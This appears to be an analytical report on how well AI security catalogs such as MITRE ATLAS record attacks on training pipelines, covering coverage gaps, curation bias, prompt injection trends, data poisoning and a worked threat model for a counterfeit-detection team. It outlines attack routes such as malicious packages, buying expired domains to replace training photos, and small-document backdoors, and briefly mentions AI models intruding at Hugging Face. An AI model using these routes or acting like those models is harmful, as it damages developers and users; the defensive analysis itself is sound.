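The datasets were internal, and it isn't clear whether Hugging Face used them for training. The case also fits poorly in a catalog of adversaries, because MITRE's definition of a Realized technique requires a threat actor, and it's debatable whether a company's runaway models qualify. "Incident" would be a better ATLAS label than "Exercise", as it was for PyTorch, because Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part.

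### Gaps or delays?

ATLAS had only about two weeks to add the Hugging Face case before the end of July, so its absence is hardly surprising. The dates in MITRE's file suggest that longer delays are normal. They are not entirely reliable, but the recent ones look plausible:

| ATLAS incident | First public report or event | Record created | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese labs extract Claude's capabilities | February 2026 | March 2026 | 5 weeks |
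| Malicious instructions in Amazon's coding assistant | July 2025 | January 2026 | 6 months |
| Fake Postmark email tool for AI agents | September 2025 | March 2026 | 6 months |
| Storm-2139 group abuses Microsoft's AI service | January 2025 | June 2026 | 17 months |

The LiteLLM, Lightning and mistralai compromises were between two and a half and just over four months old at the end of July. MITRE may well have added some of them since.

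Delay is a much less convincing explanation for why ATLAS omits the successful attack on ultralytics, which had been public for almost 20 months. The attack would fit the technique for compromised AI software, where MITRE files the PyTorch theft. MITRE also doesn't seem to require serious damage, since ATLAS includes the Amazon case. There, someone inserted instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources, but according to Amazon a syntax error stopped the code from running.

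ATLAS does cover some pipeline attacks, but the share it covers depends heavily on which attacks are listed. Ultralytics was known to be missing from the start, so including it makes the score look worse. A narrower list of attacks on training software, clusters, datasets and model files since late 2022 would have six cases: PyTorch, ShadowRay, ultralytics, the malicious Hugging Face model files of 2025, Lightning and the Hugging Face intrusion. ATLAS has three of them, or three of four if the two from 2026 are left out to allow for delay in adding cases.

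That second list overstates ATLAS's coverage because it includes a case taken from ATLAS itself. Anyone who quotes a single coverage figure should say which attacks they counted and how much time they allowed. With so few cases, one more hit or miss changes the percentage a lot.

### Estimating the attacks on neither list

The list of seven is also incomplete. It has no attacks from 2025, while ATLAS has three supply-chain incidents from that year: the malicious model files, the Amazon case and the Postmark case. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, is meant for estimating a total from the overlap between two incomplete catalogs.

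Let n1 be the number of attacks in one catalog, n2 the number in another, m the number in both, and N the unknown total. If an attack's presence in one catalog has no bearing on its presence in the other, the second catalog should contain the same share of the first catalog's attacks as it does of all attacks. So m ÷ n1 = n2 ÷ N, which gives

N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

For attacks up to July 2026, take the three ATLAS incidents from 2025 and the five cases from the list. None is in both, so the formula requires division by zero. A standard correction for small samples avoids this:

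N ≈ (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

This gives 4 × 6 ÷ 1 − 1, or 23 attacks, of which the two sources together contain eight.

Suppose someone at MITRE reads public reports about ultralytics and adds the case to ATLAS. Then n1 is 4 and m is 1, and the estimate falls by nine attacks to 5 × 6 ÷ 2 − 1, or 14.

Catalogs share sources. Three ATLAS records, including the one on LLMjacking, link to entries in the AI Incident Database. The package databases OSV and GCVE are an extreme case because they publish records with the same identifiers. For two identical catalogs of 50 attacks, the formula would estimate a total of 50 × 50 ÷ 50, or 50 attacks, which would suggest that neither catalog had missed any.

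Even if the catalogs don't copy from each other, the estimate is too low when some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Imagine 100 attacks, of which 20 are noisy, like a cryptocurrency miner that uses the whole processor, and 80 are quiet. Two independent catalogs each include 80 percent of the noisy attacks and 5 percent of the quiet ones. Each then has 20 attacks, and about 13 are in both. The estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31, less than a third of the true number.

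An opposite error makes the estimate too high, because catalogs with different purposes overlap less than independent ones would. ATLAS has recently concentrated on AI agents and language models, while the list of seven consists mostly of hijacked packages. The lack of overlap may therefore reflect different subject matter more than a large number of unknown attacks, so the figure of 23 deserves little weight.

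No version of the calculation can count unpublished attacks, because the list includes only cases that a maintainer, a victim or a security company wrote about.

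## How does curation bias the record?

The attacks missing from ATLAS probably differ from the recorded ones, which makes the gaps matter more. Noisy attacks are more likely to be recorded than quiet ones, and new kinds of attack are more likely to be recorded than familiar ones. Researchers' demonstrations are the most likely to be recorded, because researchers usually want others to read about them.

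### Four filters

An attack becomes a case study only if someone notices it, someone who knows about it discloses it, somebody submits the account to MITRE or MITRE's staff find it, and MITRE accepts it. The share of attacks that a catalog includes is the product of the pass rates at these four steps, so a very low rate at one step is enough to exclude nearly all attacks of a given kind.

Even large attacks can go unnoticed for a long time. According to MITRE's July 2026 data file, attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months when the security company Oligo discovered the ShadowRay campaign. The file also includes a data poisoning case that came to light because it was clumsy. In 2020, McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had generated many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time to VirusTotal,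 a platform for sharing suspicious files. Several security vendors began to classify the variants as ransomware, although most wouldn't run. An attacker who spread the uploads over a year might have poisoned the same data unnoticed.

Whether an incident is disclosed depends on who gains from disclosing it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) observes that organizations often investigate AI security incidents internally and that what they learn stays inside the company. A victim that goes public may lose customers, whereas a security company that writes about someone else's breach gets publicity for its products.

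Publicity also helps a case pass the third filter. Of the 68 records in the July 2026 file, 63 cite at least one published source, so MITRE or a contributor could have found most of the cases by reading. The other five cite nothing. They include the VirusTotal case, one of the few recorded poisonings, so readers can't check it against an original account.

The last filter seems to favor novelty. MITRE's 2022 conditions for a case don't mention it, but Colter and colleagues wrote that the new case studies of 2024 "illustrate novel AI attack procedures". This suits a knowledge base of techniques, where one good example of each may be enough, but it means that a very common attack can have only one record, just like a rare one. ATLAS has one case study of LLMjacking, the theft of access to language models. According to a note from April 2025, the attacks were still going on and the record covers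 only the first report. Novelty may also partly explain why ATLAS lacks several hijacked packages, since the PyTorch case already illustrates credential theft through a malicious package.

An example with invented numbers shows how the filters work together. Suppose that in one year attackers break into training clusters 100 times to mine cryptocurrency and silently poison training data 100 times.

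| Stage | Cryptomining intrusions | Silent data poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Noticed | 80 (80%) | 10 (10%) |
| Disclosed | 24 (30% of those) | 2 (20% of those) |
| Submitted or found, and accepted | 12 (half of those) | 1 (half of those) |

This catalog would make cryptomining look twelve times as common as poisoning, when the two were equally common. Most of the distortion comes from the first filter, which cryptomining is eight times as likely to pass. Disclosure increases the ratio by another factor of 1.5. The catalog's staff add no distortion, because they treat both kinds alike. If they recorded every published case, the catalog would have 24 cryptomining intrusions and 2 poisonings, and the ratio would still be twelve to one.

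The single recorded poisoning is also only an average. Each of the year's 100 poisonings has a 1 percent chance of being recorded (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5). If the cases are independent, the chance that none of them enters the catalog is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

If researchers also carry out 100 demonstrations, they will know about all of them. If they publish 80 and the catalog includes half of those, it gains 40 records, about three times as many as it has from all 200 real attacks. ATLAS itself has a similar imbalance, with 50 exercises and 18 incidents, though many other combinations of detection, publication and inclusion rates could produce the same result.

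### Who supplies the cases

ATLAS lists who carried out each exercise and, for nearly every incident, who reported it. The following breakdown groups all 68 records by these names. Some of the groupings are debatable. For example, the ten incidents reported by security companies include one from Microsoft's incident response team.

| Source of the case | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
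| Security companies | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| Independent researchers | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Academic and research-lab groups | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Victims | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Microsoft's red teams and security researchers | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Governments | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Others | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 50 | 68 |

Security companies supplied 54 percent of the ATLAS cases. That doesn't make the cases wrong, but a company that sells protection for AI agents has a reason to study attacks on agents, and it will rarely spend months on an attack that none of its products could stop.

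A few prolific sources also strongly influence the catalog. Five of the ten exercises by independent researchers come from one blog, Embrace the Red, and two more come from one person, Jamieson O'Reilly. Microsoft's staff carried out or reported eight cases. If any of these sources had worked on poisoned datasets instead of chatbots, the catalog would look noticeably different.

Victims reported six of the cases in the table. Microsoft reported two, and PyTorch, Amazon, Anthropic and the identity-verification company ID.me reported one each. All of these organizations develop or sell AI technology. No hospital, bank or manufacturer has a case in ATLAS about an attack on a model it trained for its own use. Many such organizations now train or fine-tune models, so the most likely explanation is that they don't notice attacks or don't talk about them.

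Several banks and a health company help expand ATLAS. The lists of Secure AI project participants published by MITRE in 2024 and by Cunningham and Dotter in 2026 include 22 organizations combined. Only four of them are also sources of cases: Microsoft, HiddenLayer, Cato Networks and Fujitsu. These four account for 9 of the 46 cases MITRE has added since the project began.

That overlap is fairly weak evidence of influence. HiddenLayer and Cato were on the 2024 list but not the 2026 one, and they may have stopped participating before their cases were added to the file between those dates. MITRE might well have chosen the same cases without their involvement, since the research was public. A company can also have influence without being a member. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, is on neither list, but it worked with MITRE on a set of agent techniques in 2025 and has two case studies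 of its own.

### The turn toward prompt injection

The first 16 records in ATLAS contain no prompt injection. Half are about evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Typical targets were malware detectors and face recognition systems.

In March 2023, MITRE added a case in which a researcher used prompt injection to steal a password-like key from MathGPT, a web application that solved math problems. Judging by their names and descriptions, 26 of the 52 records from that one onward involve prompt injection in some form. MITRE's list of techniques changed in the same direction. In its September 2025 release, MITRE added techniques for reading an AI agent's configuration and for stealing data through an agent's tools, and renamed an older entry about plugins to cover agents.

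Some of this change reflects companies' growing use of language models. Few had one connected to their email in 2020, and a great many do now. MITRE and its partners also chose this direction openly. When HiddenLayer announced that it was joining Secure AI, it listed new case studies on generative AI among the project's aims.

Of the 26 prompt injection cases in ATLAS, 25 are exercises. The only incident is prototype malware that Check Point found in 2025. It contained text meant to persuade an AI scanner to report no malware, but the text did not work on the models Check Point tested. The shift toward prompt injection in ATLAS therefore reflects what researchers demonstrate, and the catalog contains hardly any evidence about how often criminals use it. Prompt injection is also convenient to demonstrate because a researcher needs only an account and some time, whereas a convincing demonstration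 of a poisoned training run may require a dataset, a cluster and weeks of work.

Attention also affects how quickly MITRE adds a case. Four exercises against the agent OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, took place between January 25 and February 3, 2026, and MITRE created records for all four on February 6. The much older ultralytics compromise still had no record at the end of July.

The catalog's older records are in one respect more useful for studying training pipelines, because the first 16 include both incidents in which outsiders tampered with the data a model learned from, Tay and VirusTotal. None of the 13 incidents added since is of that kind. Attackers may have lost interest in poisoning, but it's at least as likely that MITRE and its contributors were focusing on other kinds of incidents.

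### When researchers break in

MITRE labels the 2020 Clearview AI case an incident. Researchers from the security company spiderSilk got into a private code repository belonging to Clearview, which makes a face recognition tool for police. The repository had a password, but a misconfiguration let anyone register an account. The repository contained working credentials, copies of Clearview's applications, and keys to cloud storage with 70,000 video samples.

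In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of ClawdBot control interfaces exposed on the internet. He got into some of them and found keys to the owners' other services. He also had ClawdBot run commands, which in at least one case gave him full control of its container. MITRE labels this case an exercise.

The two cases are alike in the ways that should determine their labels. Both involved researchers, real systems and sensitive credentials, and neither description mentions permission from the owners. If anything, O'Reilly went further, because he ran commands. The Clearview record dates from October 2020, when ATLAS was new, so MITRE may have since changed what it counts as an incident. But MITRE edited the record in March 2025 and kept the label.

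MITRE's "exercise" label is doubtful in other cases too. O'Reilly published a malicious add-on for ClawdBot, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. MITRE calls this an exercise, and O'Reilly used the access only to warn the users, but they hadn't agreed to a test. In another exercise, a researcher created accounts on Hugging Face that impersonated real companies, and employees asked to join. The researcher could then replace any models they uploaded. MITRE also labels the MathGPT case an exercise, although its description uses the words "in this incident".

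The number of incidents therefore depends on how an incident is defined. If it requires a malicious attacker, Clearview doesn't count and ATLAS has at most 17. If it only requires that someone got into other people's systems without evident permission, at least the four exercises just described also count, bringing the total to at least 22. The choice of definition matters more for pipelines than for the catalog as a whole, because Clearview and the Hugging Face impersonation are among the few cases that reached stored data or a model registry.

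### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Researchers and criminals had already diverged on an older subject, evasion. A gradient describes how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An attacker can use it to calculate a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier misclassify it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and have written thousands of papers about these attacks and how to defend against them.

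Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* whether anyone outside research computes gradients to attack models. The question came out of a 2022 seminar on machine learning security, which opened with a survey of practitioners. Some had replied "Why do so?" when asked whether they secured their models. Industry participants at the seminar remarked that real attackers guess.

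The team first searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined 100 pages that seemed to evade the detector and found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades, such as altering a company's logo, but no sign that the phishers had used gradients.

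In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a criminal probably cares more about the time it takes. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defenses against them, and only 3 of those gave a monetary cost.

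Apruzzese and colleagues don't claim to have proved that real attackers never use gradients. They call such a proof a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that nobody could reasonably provide, and they ask for better forensic methods. The first filter also affects their sample, which consists of pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A very good adversarial example would have led the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page might never have entered the sample.

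The evasion incidents in ATLAS nevertheless support the main finding. Two men defrauded a Chinese tax system of $77 million with black-market photos and software that added blinking eyes. Another man put on wigs to match the photos on fake driver's licenses, got past ID.me's checks, and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. The exercises are much more sophisticated. In one, researchers built a copy of an email filter and used it to find words that would get a malicious message through.

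MITRE later turned the phishing study into a case, which it labels an incident. The case describes altered logos that evaded the detector's brand recognition, though other parts of the detector still flagged the pages. The paper came out in December 2022, and the record dates from September 2025, 33 months later.

Later work has repeated the finding without adding much evidence. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence" of documented cases in which malicious actors caused harm with gradient-based examples, after a decade of research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions, citing Apruzzese and colleagues. It adds one explanation, that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. Neither paper seems to be based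 on a new search for cases, so the two papers and the original finding are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The history of gradient-based attacks suggests that the number of demonstrations doesn't reliably predict how often attackers will use a technique. Some demonstrated attacks may still spread beyond the laboratory. Prompt injection requires only text and no mathematics, so criminals have much less reason to avoid it. Whether they will use poisoning is harder to predict. Uploading bad data can take little effort, but making a model misbehave in a specific way takes planning, and an attacker who wants money can steal credentials instead.

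Research on machine learning security may also neglect pipelines. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Their worries don't measure which attacks they experience, but they are a reason not to infer the threats practitioners face from the mix of published demonstrations.

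### Does ATLAS claim to be representative?

MITRE could fairly reply that it never offered ATLAS as a statistical sample. A MITRE leaflet (2023) describes ATLAS as a "living knowledge base" built on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. Its stated uses include informing analysts about realistic threats and helping organizations test their own systems. For those purposes, a wide range of attacks is more useful than a representative sample, and a demonstration can be as instructive as a real attack. The maturity grades also separate techniques that real attackers have used from those that only researchers have used.

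This is a good answer to anyone who accuses MITRE of exaggerating, but it is less helpful to users, who have to set priorities. The July 2026 file includes advice for red teams to take attack methods from ATLAS and rank them by likelihood and severity, but it gives no likelihoods. Cunningham and Dotter say that filtering by maturity grade helps users to "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". But the grades depend on the same four filters as the cases. If criminals use a technique only in attacks that no one notices, its grade will stay at Demonstrated, and a user who filters for mature threats won't see it.

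### Confidential reporting

Confidential reporting could improve the second filter, disclosure. In the invented example, if victims reported every attack they noticed and the catalog still recorded half of the reports, it would list 40 cryptomining intrusions and 5 poisonings. The catalog would record many more attacks, and the ratio would fall from 12:1 to 8:1. The rest of the distortion would remain because victims can't report attacks they haven't noticed.

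MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative has been open since the fall of 2024. It builds on two years of similar work within the ATLAS community, and MITRE compares it to a system it runs for sharing aviation safety data. Colter and colleagues write that the reports use STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyberattacks. They say it is useful to share details about the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. Detection details would be especially valuable because ATLAS case studies have no field for them and they bear directly on the first filter.

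It is hard to tell what the initiative has produced. Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, announced plans to "expedite" it and to distribute anonymized information about attacks and failures. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 45 new techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies from the next phase of Secure AI. They didn't say how many incidents had been shared or mention the initiative by name. MITRE doesn't seem to have published even a yearly total, which it could probably do without identifying anyone.

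The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is newer and has produced less. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, published the proposal for it on August 4. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it. Organizations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and publish advice. Its reviews would cover supply-chain dependencies as well as models and tools, so a compromised training package could be in scope.

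The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems. However, Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE members would have to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records, and Cybersecurity Dive mentions a 72-hour deadline for notifying customers. Strict rules should make members' reports more complete, but they may also deter some companies from joining.

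Near misses are the most promising part of the SAFE plan. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who points out that nobody publishes cases in which an agent probes a boundary and fails. The same is true of poisoned datasets that developers catch before training. But Krell is talking about agents, as is most of the coverage of SAFE, and an exchange that collects mainly agent failures would push the record further toward agents, as ATLAS has already done.

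So far SAFE consists of a draft and a request for comments. It has published no findings, and Techzine's report that the alliance was moving to the Linux Foundation still described what SAFE was expected to do. The alliance's membership is another concern. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not part of the alliance at its launch. Those three companies run some of the largest training pipelines, and OpenAI's models carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

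## How can a threat modeler use the catalogs?

The catalogs help a threat modeler find routes into a training pipeline, but they are a poor guide to which routes to prioritize. In *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, Cheah (2026) gives the four questions behind most threat modeling: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? ATLAS helps answer the second, though Cheah warns that a taxonomy alone is not enough.

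### What a record does and doesn't show

A well-documented incident shows that an attack route exists. In 2022, someone got code onto developers' machines by registering the name of a PyTorch dependency on PyPI, so a threat model can't dismiss that route as theoretical.

The record also lists steps the attacker took, which give some idea of the skill required. For the VirusTotal poisoning, MITRE notes that the actor made the variants with metame, a simple tool for rewriting program code, so a defender shouldn't assume that only experts can poison data. The list may be incomplete, though, as it is for PyTorch.

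Once the attack's steps are known, a defender can ask which control would have interrupted it. An installer that accepts only files with a known hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, would have rejected the fake PyTorch dependency. That conclusion applies only to the attack as it happened. Hash checking would not have protected someone who recorded the hash of ultralytics 8.3.41 on the day it came out, because the official file was malicious.

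Exercises support the same inferences, though they don't show whether a real attacker would find the attack worth the effort. They can also serve as drills. Trend Micro, for example, describes its container registry case as a reproducible scenario that defenders can simulate to improve detection and incident response.

A catalog record doesn't show that the attack route it describes is more likely than another. Foundjem and colleagues call several techniques "dominant", including poisoning models that many parties train together, but most of their items came from research papers.

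The absence of a record also doesn't show that an attack is rare. In 2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues listed five kinds of attack that ATLAS didn't include, among them malicious fine-tuning and Rowhammer, in which an attacker flips bits in a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighboring cells. Both were known to work, and a threat modeler who used only ATLAS would have missed them.

### What a count of zero means

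Suppose a catalog has no records of some kind of attack for a whole year. With N pipelines, p attacks per pipeline per year and coverage c, the expected number of records is N × p × c. If attacks happen independently, the chance of getting no records at all is

e^(−N × p × c)

This chance falls to 5 percent when N × p × c is about 3. By the usual statistical standard, a zero is therefore compatible with any rate up to

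p = 3 ÷ (N × c)

| Pipelines exposed | Share of attacks recorded | Highest yearly rate compatible with zero records |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3% |
| 500 | 1% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 300%, or three attacks per pipeline |

A count of zero puts no upper bound on the number or rate of backdoors planted through training data, because nobody knows the coverage or the number of pipelines. If the coverage c were known, the total number of attacks could be limited to 3 ÷ c, but limiting the rate would also require the number of pipelines. Knowing only the number of pipelines would limit neither, since the coverage might be almost nothing.

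A deliberate search that finds no attacks is better evidence than a lack of catalog entries. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) wrote *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, the study behind the ATLAS case on expired domains. They also checked whether anyone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

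"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a check of every domain with more than ten images in CC-3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. Only one fit the pattern of a poisoning attack, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison found two more, but their owners had only let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images. In LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, 4.2 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

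This search covered a known number of domains, so it gives a loose bound on how many were malicious. If the sample had been 3,000 domains drawn at random, the same arithmetic would allow up to 0.1 percent of the 4.2 million to be malicious, or 4,200 domains. An attacker would need far fewer, since $60 a year was enough to control 0.01 percent of the images. The search also couldn't detect an attacker who hacked a website instead of buying its domain. The last snapshot dates from August 2022, before the paper on the attack came out.

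### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't yet build robust models, meaning models that an outsider can't reliably force to behave as they want. They took their cases mainly from ATLAS, so their review is a good test of how far the catalog can support a practical decision.

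They start with costs. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of predictions that are attacks (not the yearly rate used above). If every attack succeeds against the normal model and all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

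z = A × p

If a non-robust model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of its predictions are attacked, a robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using, even if training it costs nothing extra. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may do far more damage than an ordinary error, which would favor the robust model.

They then look for six features that would make a recorded attack less worrying in practice. As questions, these are:

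- Did the attacker pass up an easier way to get the same result?
- Would the attack fail to achieve what a real attacker wants?
- Could the defender largely prevent it with existing measures outside machine learning?
- Did it happen only in an academic setting, with tidy data and no complete system?
- Did academics carry it out under realistic conditions but without malice?
- Did outsiders report it to the victim, who fixed the problem, with no confirmed use by criminals?

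They conclude that a lapse in basic security caused the Clearview AI incident, in which a misconfigured repository exposed code and data, and that outsiders disclosed it. They suggest keeping the original data offline and marking the working copy so that the owner can recognize it if someone steals it. A robust model would have been a second line of defense.

They left the Tay chatbot out of the case list because its attackers used only human effort, but they discuss it elsewhere. Microsoft let Tay learn from live Twitter data without human sign-off. They argue that screening the incoming data and reviewing each update would have greatly reduced the risk, and would have cost much less than building a robust Tay or suffering the public relations damage.

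Among their eight cases, Cylance had the clearest need for robustness, because anyone could buy its malware detector and take it apart. They also recommend robustness to governments and their suppliers, to banks and other high-value targets, and to companies whose models go into other people's products. They advise everyone else to keep it on a long-term roadmap, since attackers will turn to the model once other routes become harder.

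They are much more dismissive of poisoning. They put its probability at about zero whether the attacker knows everything, something or almost nothing about the system. They argue that careful tests often find poisoning ineffective, that companies can check who labels their data or return to an older version, and that an attacker who must change a lot of data has better options.

That estimate is the weakest part of the paper. Raff and colleagues say the values come from the scenarios and their own judgment, so they are not measurements. They also looked for a poisoning case in which the attacker had limited knowledge, found none, and suspect that such attacks are too difficult. But they found none largely because their selection rules removed the obvious candidates. The rule against human-only attacks excluded Tay, and the rule against cases without an outside reference would have excluded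 VirusTotal.

In October 2025, Raff and colleagues published a revised version with the same cases and verdicts. They added a caution that the ratings apply to an average company and may be wrong for a particular one.

### Would ordinary controls stop the attacks nobody sees?

More generally, recorded cases can make ordinary controls look more effective than they are. Suppose these controls would stop all of 50 noisy attacks and none of 50 quiet ones, and a catalog records 20 of the noisy attacks and one quiet one. The controls would have stopped 95 percent of the recorded attacks but only half of all attacks. In practice, noisy attacks are more likely to be noticed and disclosed, so a review based on ATLAS will tend to overstate how well ordinary security works.

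Evidence from outside the catalogs gives Raff and colleagues some support. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and estimated how many security incidents had never reached the media. It concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents. A survey can capture incidents that were never made public, but not those that practitioners failed to notice. The paper also cites a study of 83 practitioners whose awareness of security was low overall.

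Later research weakens the argument that poisoning takes too much effort. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data, so a larger dataset doesn't dilute the poison as one might expect.

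Checking the data may not be enough either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoned dataset that survived 11 defenses, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. According to the paper, even a defender who knew exactly how the poison got there couldn't filter it out. The method relies on model-generated text, so it is a greater concern for teams that fine-tune on such text than for teams that collect photographs.

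Both results are demonstrations and don't show that criminals have started poisoning models. But they undermine two of the three reasons for assigning a probability near zero.

The practical advice holds up better than the estimate because many ordinary controls prevent an attack whether or not anyone would have noticed it. A hash check, for example, rejects a replaced image even if no person could see anything wrong with it. Raff and colleagues similarly propose digitally signing each example together with its label, which would expose later changes but not poison already present at signing. A model trained to resist altered inputs, however, may still learn a backdoor from its training data.

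### A worked threat model

As a hypothetical example, a team of six runs a service that spots counterfeit phone chargers in photos that online marketplaces take of stock arriving at their warehouses. The team trains its model from a public list of 400,000 web addresses of product photos, each labeled genuine or counterfeit. Every three months, it downloads all the photos again and retrains the model, holding back a tenth of them to measure accuracy.

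Every Monday the team rebuilds its training machine with the newest versions of 140 packages from PyPI. The team saves checkpoints to cloud storage and keeps a single key that can both read and write them on the training machine and on everyone's laptop.

| Route | Catalog evidence | ATLAS grade | Exposure | Consequence | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | 6 attacks: PyTorch, ultralytics, LiteLLM (twice), Lightning, mistralai | Realized | 140 packages, updated weekly | Theft of every key on the machine | Fair, because other users often raise the alarm |
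| Photos replaced on expired domains | 2 poisonings by other means (Tay, VirusTotal) and 1 exercise | Realized for poisoning, Demonstrated for buying domains | Perhaps 4,000 photos, at every retraining | One maker's fakes pass as genuine | Poor |
| Checkpoints copied | 1 intrusion (Clearview) | Demonstrated for finding private models and data | One key in seven places | Counterfeiters can test designs against the model | Poor, unless someone reads the access logs |
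| Checkpoints replaced | No attacks, 1 exercise (Trend Micro) | Demonstrated | The same key, with no hashes to check | Chosen fakes pass, and the file may run code | Poor |

By catalog counts alone, the order is malicious packages (6), replaced photos (2), copied checkpoints (1) and replaced checkpoints (0).

Even this simple ranking depends on which catalogs the threat modeler uses. Five of the six package attacks come from package-advisory databases, and the July 2026 edition of ATLAS includes only the PyTorch attack. If the modeler used ATLAS alone, replaced photos would rank first, with two incidents to one package attack.

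AVID (2023) also lists the PyTorch theft, taken from ATLAS, and assigns it to five stages of a model's life cycle, from understanding the data to deployment. A threat modeler who tallied AVID's records by stage would count this theft five times.

The other columns change the order:

1. Replaced photos
2. Malicious packages
3. Replaced checkpoints
4. Copied checkpoints

Replaced photos move to the top because the exposure is continuous and the attacker has a motive. About 1 percent of the images in CC-3M were on expired domains, and the same rate would mean 4,000 photos for this team. A counterfeiter could buy the domain of a defunct electronics shop and put up photos of counterfeit chargers, which the public list would still label genuine. The team would then download those photos every time it retrained. The domain may cost the counterfeiter a few dollars a year, while making the fakes more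 convincing would add to the cost of every charger.

The team would probably not notice, because some of the replaced photos would end up in the tenth of the photos it uses to measure accuracy. They would be labeled "genuine" there too, so a prediction of "genuine" would count as correct.

The number of photos the attack would need is uncertain. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of about 400 million images in their own copy of a dataset and trained a model that misclassified a chosen image 60 percent of the time. In a second test, they got a chosen image classified as unsafe for work more than 90 percent of the time. They used a different kind of model, and getting a model to pass a whole charger design may be harder than getting it to misclassify one image.

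Malicious packages drop to second because most of the recorded attacks were short. The worse of LiteLLM's two malicious versions in March 2026 was available for 2 hours and 46 minutes. A team that uses the package and installs packages once a week would have about a 1 in 60 chance of installing during a period that short. The PyTorch attack lasted five days, so a team installing weekly would have had about a 70 percent chance of being affected.

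This ranking is close and could easily change. If the team rebuilt its machine every night, the chance of a rebuild falling within the LiteLLM window would rise to about one in nine, and packages would probably return to first place. Packages would also return to first place if the list of photos were private, since a counterfeiter wouldn't know which domains to buy.

Replaced checkpoints rise from last to third. The lack of cases in the catalogs is weak evidence that the attack is rare, because a team without hashes or logs might never discover a replacement. Anyone with the storage key could replace a checkpoint, and a malicious package could steal that key. This route still ranks below the first two because the attacker needs access to the storage, the skill to alter a model and an interest in chargers. A thief who collects keys from thousands of companies is unlikely to have all three.

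Checkpoint theft drops to last place, although the Clearview case shows that outsiders do get into storage, and attackers have used a flaw in MLflow to steal cloud credentials. Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model is often worthwhile, since the copy is at best as good as the original. Here a copy would have some value to a counterfeiter, who could test new designs in private, but the team's own model would still work.

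Defending against the two highest-ranked routes takes little effort. For packages, the team can pin the versions it uses and wait a week before installing anything new, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. A week's wait would have avoided all six attacks in the table, though it wouldn't help against malware that stayed hidden for longer.

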